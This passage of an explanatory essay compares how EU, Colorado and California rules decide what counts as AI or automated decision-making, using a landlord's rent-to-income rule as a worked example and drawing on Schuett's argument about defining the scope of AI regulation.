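Suppose a landlord rejects anyone whose rent would be more than a third of their income. An applicant earns $4,200 a month and the rent is $1,500, which is about 36%, so the answer is no. How the three sets of rules treat this depends on who or what applies the landlord's rule:

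| | EU: is it an AI system? | Colorado from 2027: does the law cover it? | California: is it automated decision-making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letting agent does the division on a calculator, considers the application and decides | No | No, because the list names calculators | No |
| A program does the division and rejects the applicant | Probably not | Probably, unless it counts as a calculator | Yes |
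| A trained model recommends a tenant, and the agent reviews the evidence and decides | Yes | Yes, if the recommendation affects the outcome | No |

The EU and California give opposite answers in the last two rows. The EU looks at where the system's method came from, so a simple rule written by people isn't AI even when somebody loses their home because of it. California looks at what is left for a person to do, and requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The teacher had much the same work to do when her calculator gave 3.5 as the number of buses to book.

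California's agency declined a request to put AI back into its definition, according to its *FSOR Appendix B*. The rules already applied to any technology that replaced human decision-making, whether or not it used AI.

Schuett (2019) similarly argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that lawmakers should avoid the term "AI" when deciding what a law covers, and should instead name the techniques, uses or abilities that cause the risks they want to reduce. A legal definition should be precise, easy to understand and practical to apply. Courts couldn't run a Turing test in every case, for example. The definition also shouldn't include things that don't need regulating. This last requirement is like Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness, except that the definition has to serve the purpose of a law instead of a science. A legislature can therefore leave calculators out because they are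 harmless, without deciding whether they are intelligent.

The laws' agreement about inference isn't much evidence about intelligence either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of the definitions came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Colorado's 2024 wording is so close to the EU's that the two probably share this source. Legislators had good reason to copy, since companies find it easier to follow similar rules in different places, but this means they didn't each conclude independently that inference separates AI from calculators.

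A law may also need to cover machines that work badly. Schuett gives the example of a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians. If the legal definition of AI required a system to achieve its goals, the car might not count as AI, though it needs regulating more than a car that drives well.
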